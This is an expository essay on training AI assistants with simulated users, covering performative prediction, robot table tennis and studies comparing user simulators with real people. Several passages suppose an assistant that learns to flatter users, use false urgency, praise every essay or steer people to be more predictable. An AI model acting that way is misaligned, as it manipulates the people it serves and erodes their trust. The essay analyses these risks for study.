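The usual remedy is to ask only a random half of the users. Comparing the two groups shows how much the question changed behaviour on average, but not how much it changed any particular person's behaviour. Researchers can also use logs instead of asking. Logs record clicks without disturbing anyone, but they don't record trust or regret.

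A long interview may change how people answer later questions. Park and colleagues interviewed participants for two hours before giving them the survey that the simulations had to predict. Putting an opinion into words may make people more likely to repeat it, which would make them look more predictable than they normally are. Since everyone did the interview first, the study cannot show whether this happened.

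### Tests that nobody can undo

An engineer can measure how far a robot's joint turns by driving it against its stop, then return it to the starting position and repeat the test. If the test might destroy a part, the manufacturer can break one and learn roughly when others from the same batch will fail. Real robots are harder to reset than simulated ones because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, nobody can place a real object in an exact position at an exact speed. But engineers can usually get close enough to repeat the test.

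Suppose a company wants to know how much flattery it takes before a particular user stops checking an assistant's advice. The direct test is to flatter the user until they stop checking. Afterwards, the company can't restore the user's earlier caution and try a different wording. Testing another user would reveal that user's limit, which may be different. A randomized trial could compare levels of flattery across thousands of people, but it would give only an average effect, not any one person's limit.

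The theorems about domain randomization assume the same condition, that a policy can get back from any state it enters. An engineer can safely find a limit by crossing it if the system recovers. The user who left after the third urgent appeal also revealed their limit, but by then the chatbot could no longer use the information.

Staying well below the limit is safer but may reveal little about it, since that user's first two responses showed no sign of it. Engineers have a similar problem with metal fatigue, but they can test samples until the metal cracks.

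Ethics also limits which tests researchers can run on people. Rawat and Rust quote a warning that a learning algorithm's poor early decisions do no harm in a simulator but can have serious consequences when people are part of the environment. Researchers can ask for consent to a risky test, but this may spoil the measurement. A person who knows a chatbot is testing their resistance to flattery will probably be on guard.

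An assistant can harmlessly test most of what it needs to know about a user. If it doesn't know whether someone prefers short or long answers, it can try one of each. The user may be briefly annoyed, but they can still react normally to the next answer.

### Learning about one user during a conversation

Online adaptation can use such small tests without a separate measurement stage. In their 2025 robot experiments, Iannotta and colleagues tried training a network in three ways: to predict true values such as mass and friction, to summarize recent events in a way that helps another network predict the next state, or to summarize them in a way that helps the policy earn more reward.

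Nobody knows the true parameter values for a real person, so a network can learn to predict a user's patience directly only in a simulator where the designer has set it. The other two methods need only a record of what happened next. They also don't have to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes, because a policy can maximize clicks by using the fact that a reader clicks on sensational headlines, whether or not she wants to read them. For the same reason, nothing in these methods prevents the policy from exploiting her weakness.

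In the revised study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, matched 60.4% of people's survey answers when given only their demographic details. Always guessing the most common answer did almost as well, at 59.3%. Adding the transcript of a two-hour interview raised the model's score to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers as well raised it to 72.8%. Together, the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency of 79.5%.

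The team fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% when given the interview and survey answers of the person it was simulating, but 62.2% when given only that person's demographic details. Training on other people therefore helped little without detailed information about the individual.

In the economic games, what people said about themselves still did not improve the predictions, even with the newer model and the added survey answers. The average error was 0.29, but people's own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks, so some of the error probably came from their inconsistency. The lack of improvement is a bad sign for policies that try to infer from conversation how someone will behave, although the interviewer had not tried to find out how people make such decisions.

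A two-hour interview also provides a lot of data about one person. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words and covered each person's life story, while someone who wants a paragraph shortened may write twenty words and leave. DiDi's adaptive policy had an easier task because it could observe the same drivers day after day and needed to learn only how they responded to bonuses.

A policy that adapts to a user can quickly learn anything that affects the next reply, such as how much the user knows or whether they want an explanation, but it can't learn about slow effects in the same way. Two users may react identically to a compliment today, even if a month of compliments would make one dependent on the assistant and the other suspicious of it. To tell them apart in advance, the policy would need data on other people who had already received a month of compliments.

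## People who react to the policy

A month of compliments would also give users time to notice that the assistant compliments everybody. Patterns in their behavior that held under the old policy may then stop holding, as Lucas argued about economic policy. This is a serious problem for any simulator fitted in advance, but it may not be fatal. A mathematical theory now describes when people's reactions stabilize, and the builders of a table-tennis robot had to deal with the problem in practice.

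### Each policy gets its own world

Changing a robot's policy changes which states it visits, but not how a box in a given condition responds to a given force. The simulator therefore needs only one accurate set of transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a).

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) write the transition probabilities and rewards as P_π and r_π because both can depend on the policy π in use. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. Its designers might train it among pedestrians who are wary of cars, but once pedestrians learn that it always stops, they have less reason to wait at the kerb.

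Robots also change as they wear, but usually not in response to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) explains that most theory about changing environments assumes limited drift that happens whatever the policy does. An engineer can keep up with such drift by measuring again. When the policy causes the change, new measurements describe the world as the old policy shaped it. Training on them produces a new policy, which changes the world again.

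If the state includes people's beliefs, P_π becomes a single rule again, but nobody can fit that rule to logs in which the beliefs hardly vary. The theory of performative prediction therefore uses a cruder description that leaves out beliefs and maps each model or policy to the behaviour people show once it is in use.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

Suppose an app for learning Spanish shows every new user a forecast of the share of users who will finish the course. An encouraging forecast makes people try harder, and the share who finish turns out to be

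0.3 + 0.5 × forecast

Morgenstern would have seen this as a reason to give up on public forecasts. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published one of the first formal replies in 1954, and Herbert Simon published another that year in separate work on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones. A public forecast can still come true if some forecast p leads to an outcome of exactly p. All three economists argued that such a number exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against forecasts from 0 to 1, the curve can't start below the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast, or end above it, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere. For the Spanish course, they meet at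 0.6.

The argument shows that the right forecast exists, but the app's makers still have to find it without knowing the formula. They might publish last month's result as this month's forecast. If their first forecast is 0, the results are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, and each month halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, extended this to machine learning. In place of a single forecast they have a model with parameters θ, and in place of the finishing rate they have a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after people have reacted to the model. A model has performative stability if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges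 to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss (the model's average error) curves upwards away from the best fit. The smoothness β is an upper limit on how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Shifted data can move the best fit further when β is larger or γ is smaller. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. The Spanish course has a sensitivity of 0.5.

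Now suppose a gym publishes a forecast of the share of its members who will come on Monday evening. The members dislike crowds, and the share who come is

1 − 1.2 × forecast

with anything below 0 counting as 0. A forecast of about 0.45 would come true. But if the gym starts by forecasting 0, everybody comes. It then forecasts 1, nobody comes, and the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Starting close to 0.45 only delays this, because each round multiplies the error by 1.2. The sensitivity is too high for retraining to work, even though a correct forecast exists.

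The gym can stop the cycle by moving each forecast only halfway toward the latest result. Starting from 0, its next forecasts would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455. So the retraining method caused the cycle as much as the members did.

Smaller steps don't help when people overreact in the same direction as the forecast, which is roughly how Merton's bank failed. Suppose the share of people who join a new social network is 1.2 times the forecast, minus 0.1, and again stays between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 would come true, but a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.62, then 0.644, and eventually 1. A forecast of 0.4 eventually leads to 0. Half steps only slow this down. At either end, the forecast matches the data perfectly, and nothing in the data suggests that the other end was possible.

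### Stable but not best

Even where retraining converges, it may not converge on the best model. In the Spanish course, if each user counts as 1 for finishing and 0 for not finishing, the stable forecast of 0.6 has a mean squared error of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the app told everyone that all users finish, 80% would finish, and the error would be 0.2. The false forecast has a lower error than the true one because it makes people's behaviour more uniform.

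Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. Here the optimal forecast is 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to get a low loss, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they currently are, and steering moves people to where the model fits them better. A training program that rewards only accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

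The difference between stable and optimal models matters less when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. For the Spanish course this bound is 1, which is the entire range of possible forecasts, so the theorem doesn't narrow the possible gap. If the sensitivity ε were 0.01, the two could differ by at most 0.02.

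Mandal and colleagues give a similar example for policies, which fits the writing assistant quite well. Suppose the assistant criticises a fraction θ of essays and praises the rest. Users value each criticism at 0.5 − 0.2θ, because frequent criticism is tiresome, and each compliment at 0.5 + 0.2θ, because compliments mean more when they are rarer. An assistant that criticises a quarter of essays averages 0.525 per essay. Its logs show that compliments are worth 0.55 and criticisms 0.45, so retraining on the logs leads to an assistant that always praises. Its average falls to 0.5, because compliments are now worth less. Criticism would also be worth 0.5, so the new logs provide no reason to go back.

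Roboticists try a policy, correct the simulator and train again. With people, this form of retraining can be expected to find a stable policy at most. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work on reacting environments sought only stable policies, and it tries to find optimal ones instead. This is harder because a model's own data can confirm that it is stable but not that it is optimal, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how people would behave under the alternatives.

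It is also harder to guarantee convergence for policies than for forecasts. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the designer adds a penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The weight λ on this penalty has to exceed

12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5S ε_P) / (1 − d)⁴

where S is the number of states, d is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's, and ε_r and ε_P are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities. With 10 states, a d of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, λ has to be almost 2 million. If each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the policy would do little except minimise the penalty. Much smaller penalties may well work in practice, but this theorem doesn't promise it.

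Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that none of this requires real deployment if the designer knows people's reactions well enough to simulate them. The designer could then run as many rounds as necessary on a computer. For an assistant, this would require a user simulator that accurately predicts how people would react to policies nobody has tried.

### What calibration guarantees

Perdomo proved that calibrated forecasts are possible however people react to them, even if a slight change in the forecast makes them react very differently. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The proof requires that outcomes stay within a fixed range, that the forecast doesn't alter the facts about a person on which it is based, and that the forecaster is free to randomise.

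The method learns by making real forecasts. Before each one, the forecaster adds up past errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts. The forecaster then looks for a number at which these weighted errors cancel, going higher if forecasts near a given number have been too low and lower if they have been too high. After n forecasts, the learning stops, and the forecaster makes each new forecast using one of the n earlier forecasting rules, picked at random. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many people.

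All n outcomes have to come from real people who have been subject to the forecast. Simulated people could replace them only if they reacted as real people do, which is in doubt.

Calibration is also a low standard. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, because the two errors cancel. But the event is then practically a coin toss, and the squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce in this example. If the forecaster had said 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01. A calibrated forecaster can therefore make forecasts that leave people's behavior unpredictable, even when a different forecast would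 make it almost completely predictable.

Testing a user simulator against the current assistant's users has the same weakness. Even a perfect match would not show whether the assistant's policy is close to the worst available.

### What old logs can reveal

Trying every policy on real users would be expensive, so it matters how much a company can learn from its existing logs. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied this in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. One of their examples is a lender that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The lender wants to know who would default under a model it has not yet used.

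If the old model always gave the same prediction to people with the same features, the logs alone can't show whether its predictions affected outcomes. Suppose an applicant's outcome is x + 2 × prediction, where x is some feature such as existing debt, and the old model always predicted 3x. The logged outcomes then equal 7x, so they fit equally well with the theory that debt alone determines outcomes and predictions have no effect.

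Randomness in the old predictions would solve the problem, because similar applicants would then have received different predictions, though it would only show the effects of predictions that the old model had some chance of making for that kind of applicant. Lenders can't easily set interest rates at random, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that logs without randomness are sometimes enough. Suppose the old prediction was 3x + x², where x is the applicant's debt, and the outcomes are 7x + 2x². If the lender knows that debt by itself has a linear effect, the x² term in the outcomes must come from the predictions. Sharp cutoffs can also help. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff between "safe" and "risky" are nearly identical, so a jump in defaults there is probably an effect of the label.

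These methods work only if the company recorded its old predictions. Without randomness, they also require the effects of the features and of the prediction to simply add together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the methods on census data with reactions they had simulated. These tests confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real people meet the assumptions.

They recommend using such estimates for small changes near the old model. Their analysis of a company that ignores reactions altogether shows why distance matters. With squared error and a straight-line reaction of strength α, ignoring the reaction adds α²d² to the error, where d is the typical difference between the old and new predictions. If α is 0.5, a difference of 0.1 adds 0.0025, and a difference of 0.4 adds 0.04, sixteen times as much.

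For a chatbot, the most doubtful assumption is that people react only to the prediction they personally receive and not to the model behind it. The company could have the writing assistant praise a few mediocre essays at random, then check whether those users come back more often. That would measure the effect of a compliment from an assistant that users believe to be selective, but not the effect of praising everything, which would change that belief. To measure that, the company would have to randomise the policy itself, by giving some users an assistant that praises everything and waiting long enough for them to notice.

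### A robot that rallied with its own trainers

*i-Sim2Real* (Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google project to train a robot arm to keep up a table-tennis rally with a person. To train the robot in simulation, the roboticists needed to know how people play with a robot, but they couldn't find out until they had a robot that could play. They therefore had to retrain the robot on how people played with it.

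The team began with a very crude model of a human player. A player hit balls across the table while the robot did nothing, and the team recorded the smallest and largest values of the balls' starting position, velocity and landing point. These 16 numbers were the entire model. The robot trained in simulation on balls drawn at random from these ranges, then on the real table with the same player. The team added the player's new shots to the data, recalculated the ranges and returned to the simulator. They did this for three rounds with each of five players, which produced five separate policies.

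The simulated player changed a lot after the first round and much less after the second. For one player, the top sideways speed of the ball went from 1.70 to 3.05 metres per second and then stayed there. The team reasonably took the smaller changes as a sign that three rounds were enough, but the method partly guarantees that the changes shrink. The team added new shots to the old ones, so the ranges mostly widened, and each round left less room for the next to widen them further.

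The final policies kept up rallies of 22 hits on average, counting both sides, and 150 at best. For comparison, the team trained other policies on the first crude model only and then fine-tuned them with the players for the same total time. The repeated rounds produced rallies about 9% longer overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rallies were about 70% longer for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players, but plain fine-tuning did far better for the one advanced player. Without that player, the advantage of the repeated rounds was statistically significant.

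The team tentatively attributes the exception to the advanced player's reaction to the policy. The robot had learned to return the ball fast and with topspin. The player answered with even faster topspin, and the robot hit the ball past the end of the table. Its simulator didn't model spin, and the final practice was evidently too short to make up for that.

The team also trained policies from the start on a late version of the simulated player. For beginners and intermediates, these policies did about as well with 35% of the practice on the real table. So most of the benefit came from a better model of the person, and the earlier rounds were needed mainly to build that model. In a test with one person, a policy trained on guessed ranges, deliberately set very wide, did about 40% worse than one trained on the measured ranges, when neither had any real practice.

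The repeated rounds also helped when the policies played with people who had not trained them. These policies kept about 70% of their performance, while those given plain fine-tuning kept about 30%. However, four of the five players were among the paper's authors, and each policy came from a single run. The players may also have improved along with the robot, although they did the final tests late and did not know which policy they faced.

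The process probably settled down because the players and the robot had the same goal. The team had told the players to cooperate and to aim at one quarter of the table. Once the robot could return most of these balls, a slightly better policy gave the players little reason to play differently. In the theory's terms, their play had low sensitivity to the policy. Sensitivity was probably higher for the advanced player, who could do more with a fast ball.

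### Players who want to win

An opponent has the opposite incentive. Suppose a robot can guard the left or the right side of the table, and the opponent knows which it favours. If the robot guards the left more than half the time, the opponent sends every ball to the right. The robot retrains on those balls and guards the right, so the opponent switches to the left. Near the halfway point, a tiny change in the robot's policy reverses the opponent's behaviour, so the opponent's sensitivity to the policy has no finite bound, and retraining on the latest round never converges. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0.

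The robot can avoid being exploited by choosing at random which side to guard, with equal probability. But this solution depends on knowing that there are only two sides. A real opponent can also vary spin, speed and height, and may discover a shot that nobody has tried against the robot. In *Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Table Tennis* (2020), a robot's performance dropped when three club players tried new strokes or placements, even though they had instructions to cooperate with it.

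Retraining on human play has nevertheless worked against people who were trying to win. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) started from recordings of people playing each other. They trained a robot in simulation on the recorded balls, had it play people, added the new balls to the collection and repeated the cycle. This time the simulator drew on recorded balls instead of ranges of values. The robot had 17 separate skills, such as returning a serve with underspin. During a match, it tracked how well each skill worked against the current opponent and updated its preferences among the skills after every shot.

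It won 13 of its 29 matches against people it had never played before. It beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced. Part of the problem was that the team could not train a specialist for fast balls, because the robot was too limited physically and they had too few examples. A humanoid robot had similar trouble at tennis in August 2026. Global Times reported in *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) that it could rally with the former champion but fell flat on its back when she raised the difficulty with a high, looping ball.

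These results are encouraging for online adaptation, since the table-tennis robot had to adjust to each opponent within a match. But the opponents hadn't played the robot before either, so the matches don't show how it would do against an intermediate player who had practised against it for a month and learned how it plays.

Table tennis also limits what an opponent can do. The ball has to clear the net and land on a table less than three metres long, so a large enough collection of recorded shots will cover most of those a player can make. Conversation has no such limits, so even a large collection of recorded conversations may miss much of what a person could say.

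### Discounting a persuader

A chatbot that tries to persuade people is in some ways like the competitive robot, because its users may have reasons to resist. Gergen's students largely discounted an interviewer's approval once they had a reason to, but his experiment doesn't show how long people would take to find such a reason themselves.

People might take a long time to react to the policy. A table-tennis player knows within a second whether a shot has beaten the robot, and can try it again. A writer whose weak essay gets a compliment may not find out until a teacher reads it, and may then blame the teacher. Persuasion about politics or religion may never produce a clear result that exposes it. So the reaction to a persuasive policy could be strong but late, and a week-long test would miss it.

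People also remember earlier policies, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory assumes the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. The user described earlier, after seeing praise for 12 of 20 essays, gave a praised essay a one in three chance of being good. If the company now restores the old policy and the assistant praises 2 of the next 10 essays, the total is 14 out of 30, and the chance rises only to 43%. The user now trusts praise less than half as much as they did at the start, under the same policy. A simulator fitted to the original logs would therefore be wrong about this user, even though the policy that produced those logs is back in place.

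If users do catch on, retraining the chatbot on their new behaviour could lead it to replace flattery with another tactic, such as false urgency, until they learn to discount that too. This resembles the robot that guards the left and then the right, but the chatbot has many more tactics available, and users may be slower to see through some than others. If users never catch on, their reactions stay the same and a simulator fitted to them stays accurate, so the users who are worst at protecting themselves are the easiest to predict.

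## Does success with simulated users carry over to real ones?

Roboticists check whether a policy transfers by running it on a real robot and counting its failures. Researchers who simulate people can do something similar. They can rerun an existing test with people in place of the simulated users, train an assistant on simulated users and have people judge it, or try a simulator's recommendations on a live platform. Few have done any of these, and what they found depends a good deal on which method they chose.

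### People in place of simulated customers

τ-bench is a widely used test of AI agents in customer service. The agent works for an airline or an online shop and can look up and change records in a database. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. To pass, the agent has to leave the database in the correct state. Because the customer is a separate program, researchers can replace it with a person and keep everything else the same.

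In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. Three separate groups of people did the tasks, so the team could also measure how similar the groups were to each other. They scored similarity from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how much information each message contains, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

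The behavioural measures compare averages. If a simulator shows some habit in a share M of its messages and people show it in a share H, the score for that habit is

100 · 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

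For some purposes, DeepSeek is a better stand-in for real users than you would expect from its score of 76.0. More than two fifths of the gap between its score and the human score comes from style, and less than a twentieth comes from how often the agent succeeded. On tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with DeepSeek differed from its rate with people by about 12 percentage points on average, while its rates with different groups of people differed by about 8.

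The errors in success rates were mostly overestimates, however. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general language models, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, an email address and an order number, where a person might give a first name and wait for questions. A person may call the whole thing ridiculous when the agent makes a mistake, while the simulated customer politely tries another approach.

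The four simulators built specially to imitate users or human conversation did worse, scoring from 46.9 to 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but not because they were more realistic. A simulated user can make a test harder by playing its part badly. For example, UserLM-8b, the simulator by Naous and colleagues, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

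Better instructions did not help much either. The team wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but others became less so, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The benchmark's measure of success is also doubtful. The human customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark counted as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it counted as successes. The customers were probably wrong in some of these cases, since they can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record. But even if a simulator reproduced the official success rate exactly, a company relying on it could still misjudge how satisfied its customers will be.

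### Errors that cancel, and customers who play a part

Simulated users can give roughly the right average success rate and still be far off on particular groups of tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated runs the agent had completed, from zero to five. The average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three of the five runs.

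The first of these figures partly reflects how the team chose the tasks. If the agent's real chance of completing a task is 20%, it has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs. The agent will therefore tend to do better in later runs on tasks chosen because it failed them five times, even with the same simulated customer. This explains little of the drop from 60% to 39.0%.

The simulator was also more accurate for some groups than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The simulated rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. With young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria,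 the agent's success rates were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Making the simulated customer harder to serve would therefore correct its error for one group but might create a new error for another.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and might never notice how often it fails to clear up a misunderstanding.

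The people in both studies were playing customers from a script, so the 63.6% success rate with people is still a result about simulated customers. Someone who wants to return her own shoes knows what she bought and why she dislikes it, but a participant has to keep checking the instructions and may misread them, which probably explains some of the customers' errors. Participants also had no money at stake, so they may have been more patient than someone about to lose a fare. Errors would lower the success rate and patience would raise it, and neither study can show which effect is larger.

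*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to ordinary use. Its 146 participants described their own habits and preferences, then asked an assistant to help plan a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. The researchers assigned the tasks, but participants could reject any that did not fit their lives. People usually worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups were similar in how useful their conversations were and in whether they explored one topic thoroughly before moving to the next. Some of the differences may come from the assistants, because the simulated users always talked to GPT models and the people talked to several kinds of assistant.

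Comparisons like these test the same agent with simulated and real users. They can show that a simulator overrates an agent, but a simulator that overrated every agent by the same amount would still identify the best one. They cannot show whether practising with simulated users makes an agent better with people.

### Training on simulators and testing on people

Suh and colleagues tested that directly. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in simulated conversations, changing only the simulated user between copies. After each conversation, two language models scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on how well it had served the user's goal, and the training aimed to raise that score.

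All four kinds of simulated user came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players. One was an ordinary role-playing simulator, another began with the first message of a real conversation, and the third received a persona. The fourth kind was fine-tuned on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models.

The team then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five rounds, each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued from it. Participants could pick their topic from a list, so they had somewhat more reason to care about the result than someone given a script about a flight.

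| Simulated user in training | Score with the plain role-player (0–100) | Score with a new fine-tuned simulator (0–100) | Wins over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real first message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 59.9% | not tested |
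| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but with real people its win rate against the untrained assistant was only 50.6% (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so a small gain or loss is possible. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time, and both results are statistically significant. Since the two trained assistants differed only in the simulated user they practiced with, this is good evidence that the choice of simulated user matters and that records of real users help.

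An easier check is to try each assistant with a simulated user it did not train with. The new fine-tuned simulator in the table was trained on conversations from a later period, with different OpenAI models. The same assistant did best with this simulator as with people, while the trained assistants scored almost the same with the plain role-player. But with the new simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player also scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, an improvement not found with people. This may be because the same two language models judged both the training conversations and these tests. An assistant that had learned what those judges score highly would do well with any simulated user.

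The team tested personas and larger simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training, but not with people. Three language models checked the assistant's next reply against a list of requirements. Personas helped, but less than fine-tuning did. When the team rebuilt the role-player with personas on newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, its assistant won 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, no significant change from 61.3%. A fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A larger model can presumably learn more from the records of real users, whereas a role-player without them only becomes more fluent.

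WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark and the simulator's training data come from the same collection of conversations. The assistant's advantage was smaller in the study with people, which does not have this problem.

The extra benefit of fine-tuning was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. That makes sense if practice with users teaches an assistant to deal with people rather than to solve problems. In simulated conversations, the advantage over one of the role-players' assistants also grew with each exchange. An assistant that has practised only with cooperative users has more chances to go wrong as a difficult conversation continues.

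These results are compatible with the low scores Zhou and colleagues gave fine-tuned simulators. Playing an airline customer requires following a list of instructions much more closely than talking about a blog post does, and small models fine-tuned to sound human often follow instructions badly. A simulator can also be useful for training an assistant even if it resembles people poorly on average. To find out whether resemblance predicts usefulness in customer service, researchers would have to train agents on several of the 31 simulators and then test those agents with people.

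The experiment by Suh and colleagues used one small assistant and a few kinds of writing, and participants judged each reply right after reading it. An assistant that people prefer at first could still annoy them after a month or teach them bad habits.

### Shoppers with their own money

On a live platform, users have their own goals and nobody has asked them to act. The Taobao search policy is still one of the clearest successes there, but it had an unusual advantage. Shi and colleagues gathered their 400 million records by having the search engine serve some customers with a random policy. A random policy tries actions that a sensible one would avoid as well as those it would take, so the records included customers' reactions to both. A chatbot company could hardly gather data this way, since it would have to give its customers random replies.

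An action here is a list of numbers that determines how the search engine ranks products. The team saw that policies similar to the old one behaved in reality much as they had in simulation, while very different ones did not. They therefore replaced the reward r for an action a with

r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

where ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is a threshold and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They set ρ to 1 and μ to 0.01, so an action of size 0.51 would keep only two thirds of its reward.

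On the live site, customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages that the simulator-trained policy produced, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies trained directly on the same records to imitate the rankings that led to purchases. Simulation therefore made better use of the records than imitation did. But neither of those two policies was Taobao's regular search engine, so the experiment doesn't show how much the company would have gained by switching.

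Shi and colleagues also tested how quickly the advantage would fade. They trained a policy in a simulator built from one day's records, then tried it in simulators built from records one day, one week and one month later. Its advantage over a random policy shrank but did not disappear. When they built the training simulator by copying recorded behaviour, the resulting policy did worse than random after a month. However, all of these tests were run in simulation. The later customers had also presumably not been exposed to the new policy, in which case the tests measure how shoppers change on their own, not how they react to the policy.

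### Predicting the result of an A/B test

An A/B test shows each user one of two versions of a site, chosen at random, and compares the results. Researchers can check a simulator against past A/B tests, without experimenting on the live site again, by running simulated users on both versions and seeing whether the same difference appears.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, tested simulators on two policies that rank products on a large Asian shopping platform. They gave each simulator the same 10,000 users and divided the simulated change in click rate between the policies by the real change, so a perfect simulator would score 1. Their own simulator, fine-tuned on recorded shopping sessions, scored 0.713. Four earlier simulators scored between 0.020 and 0.297. Without the fine-tuning, the small language model underlying their simulator scored 0.004, so its simulated shoppers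 hardly reacted to the change in policy. Two versions of GPT-6 exaggerated the change, scoring 1.576 and 2.154, much as GPT-4 exaggerated the effects of survey experiments.

All eight simulators got the direction of the effect right, which would be enough to choose between the two policies. But a test on one pair of policies can't distinguish a simulator that always overstates effects by 58%, which would be easy to correct, from one that overstates some effects and reverses others, which would be dangerous.

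The study also shows that predicting individual actions is a poor substitute for this kind of test. The team's simulator matched a shopper's exact next action 32% of the time, and one of the earlier simulators did so 31% of the time. But the team's simulator reproduced 71% of the effect on clicks, while the earlier one reproduced only 19%.

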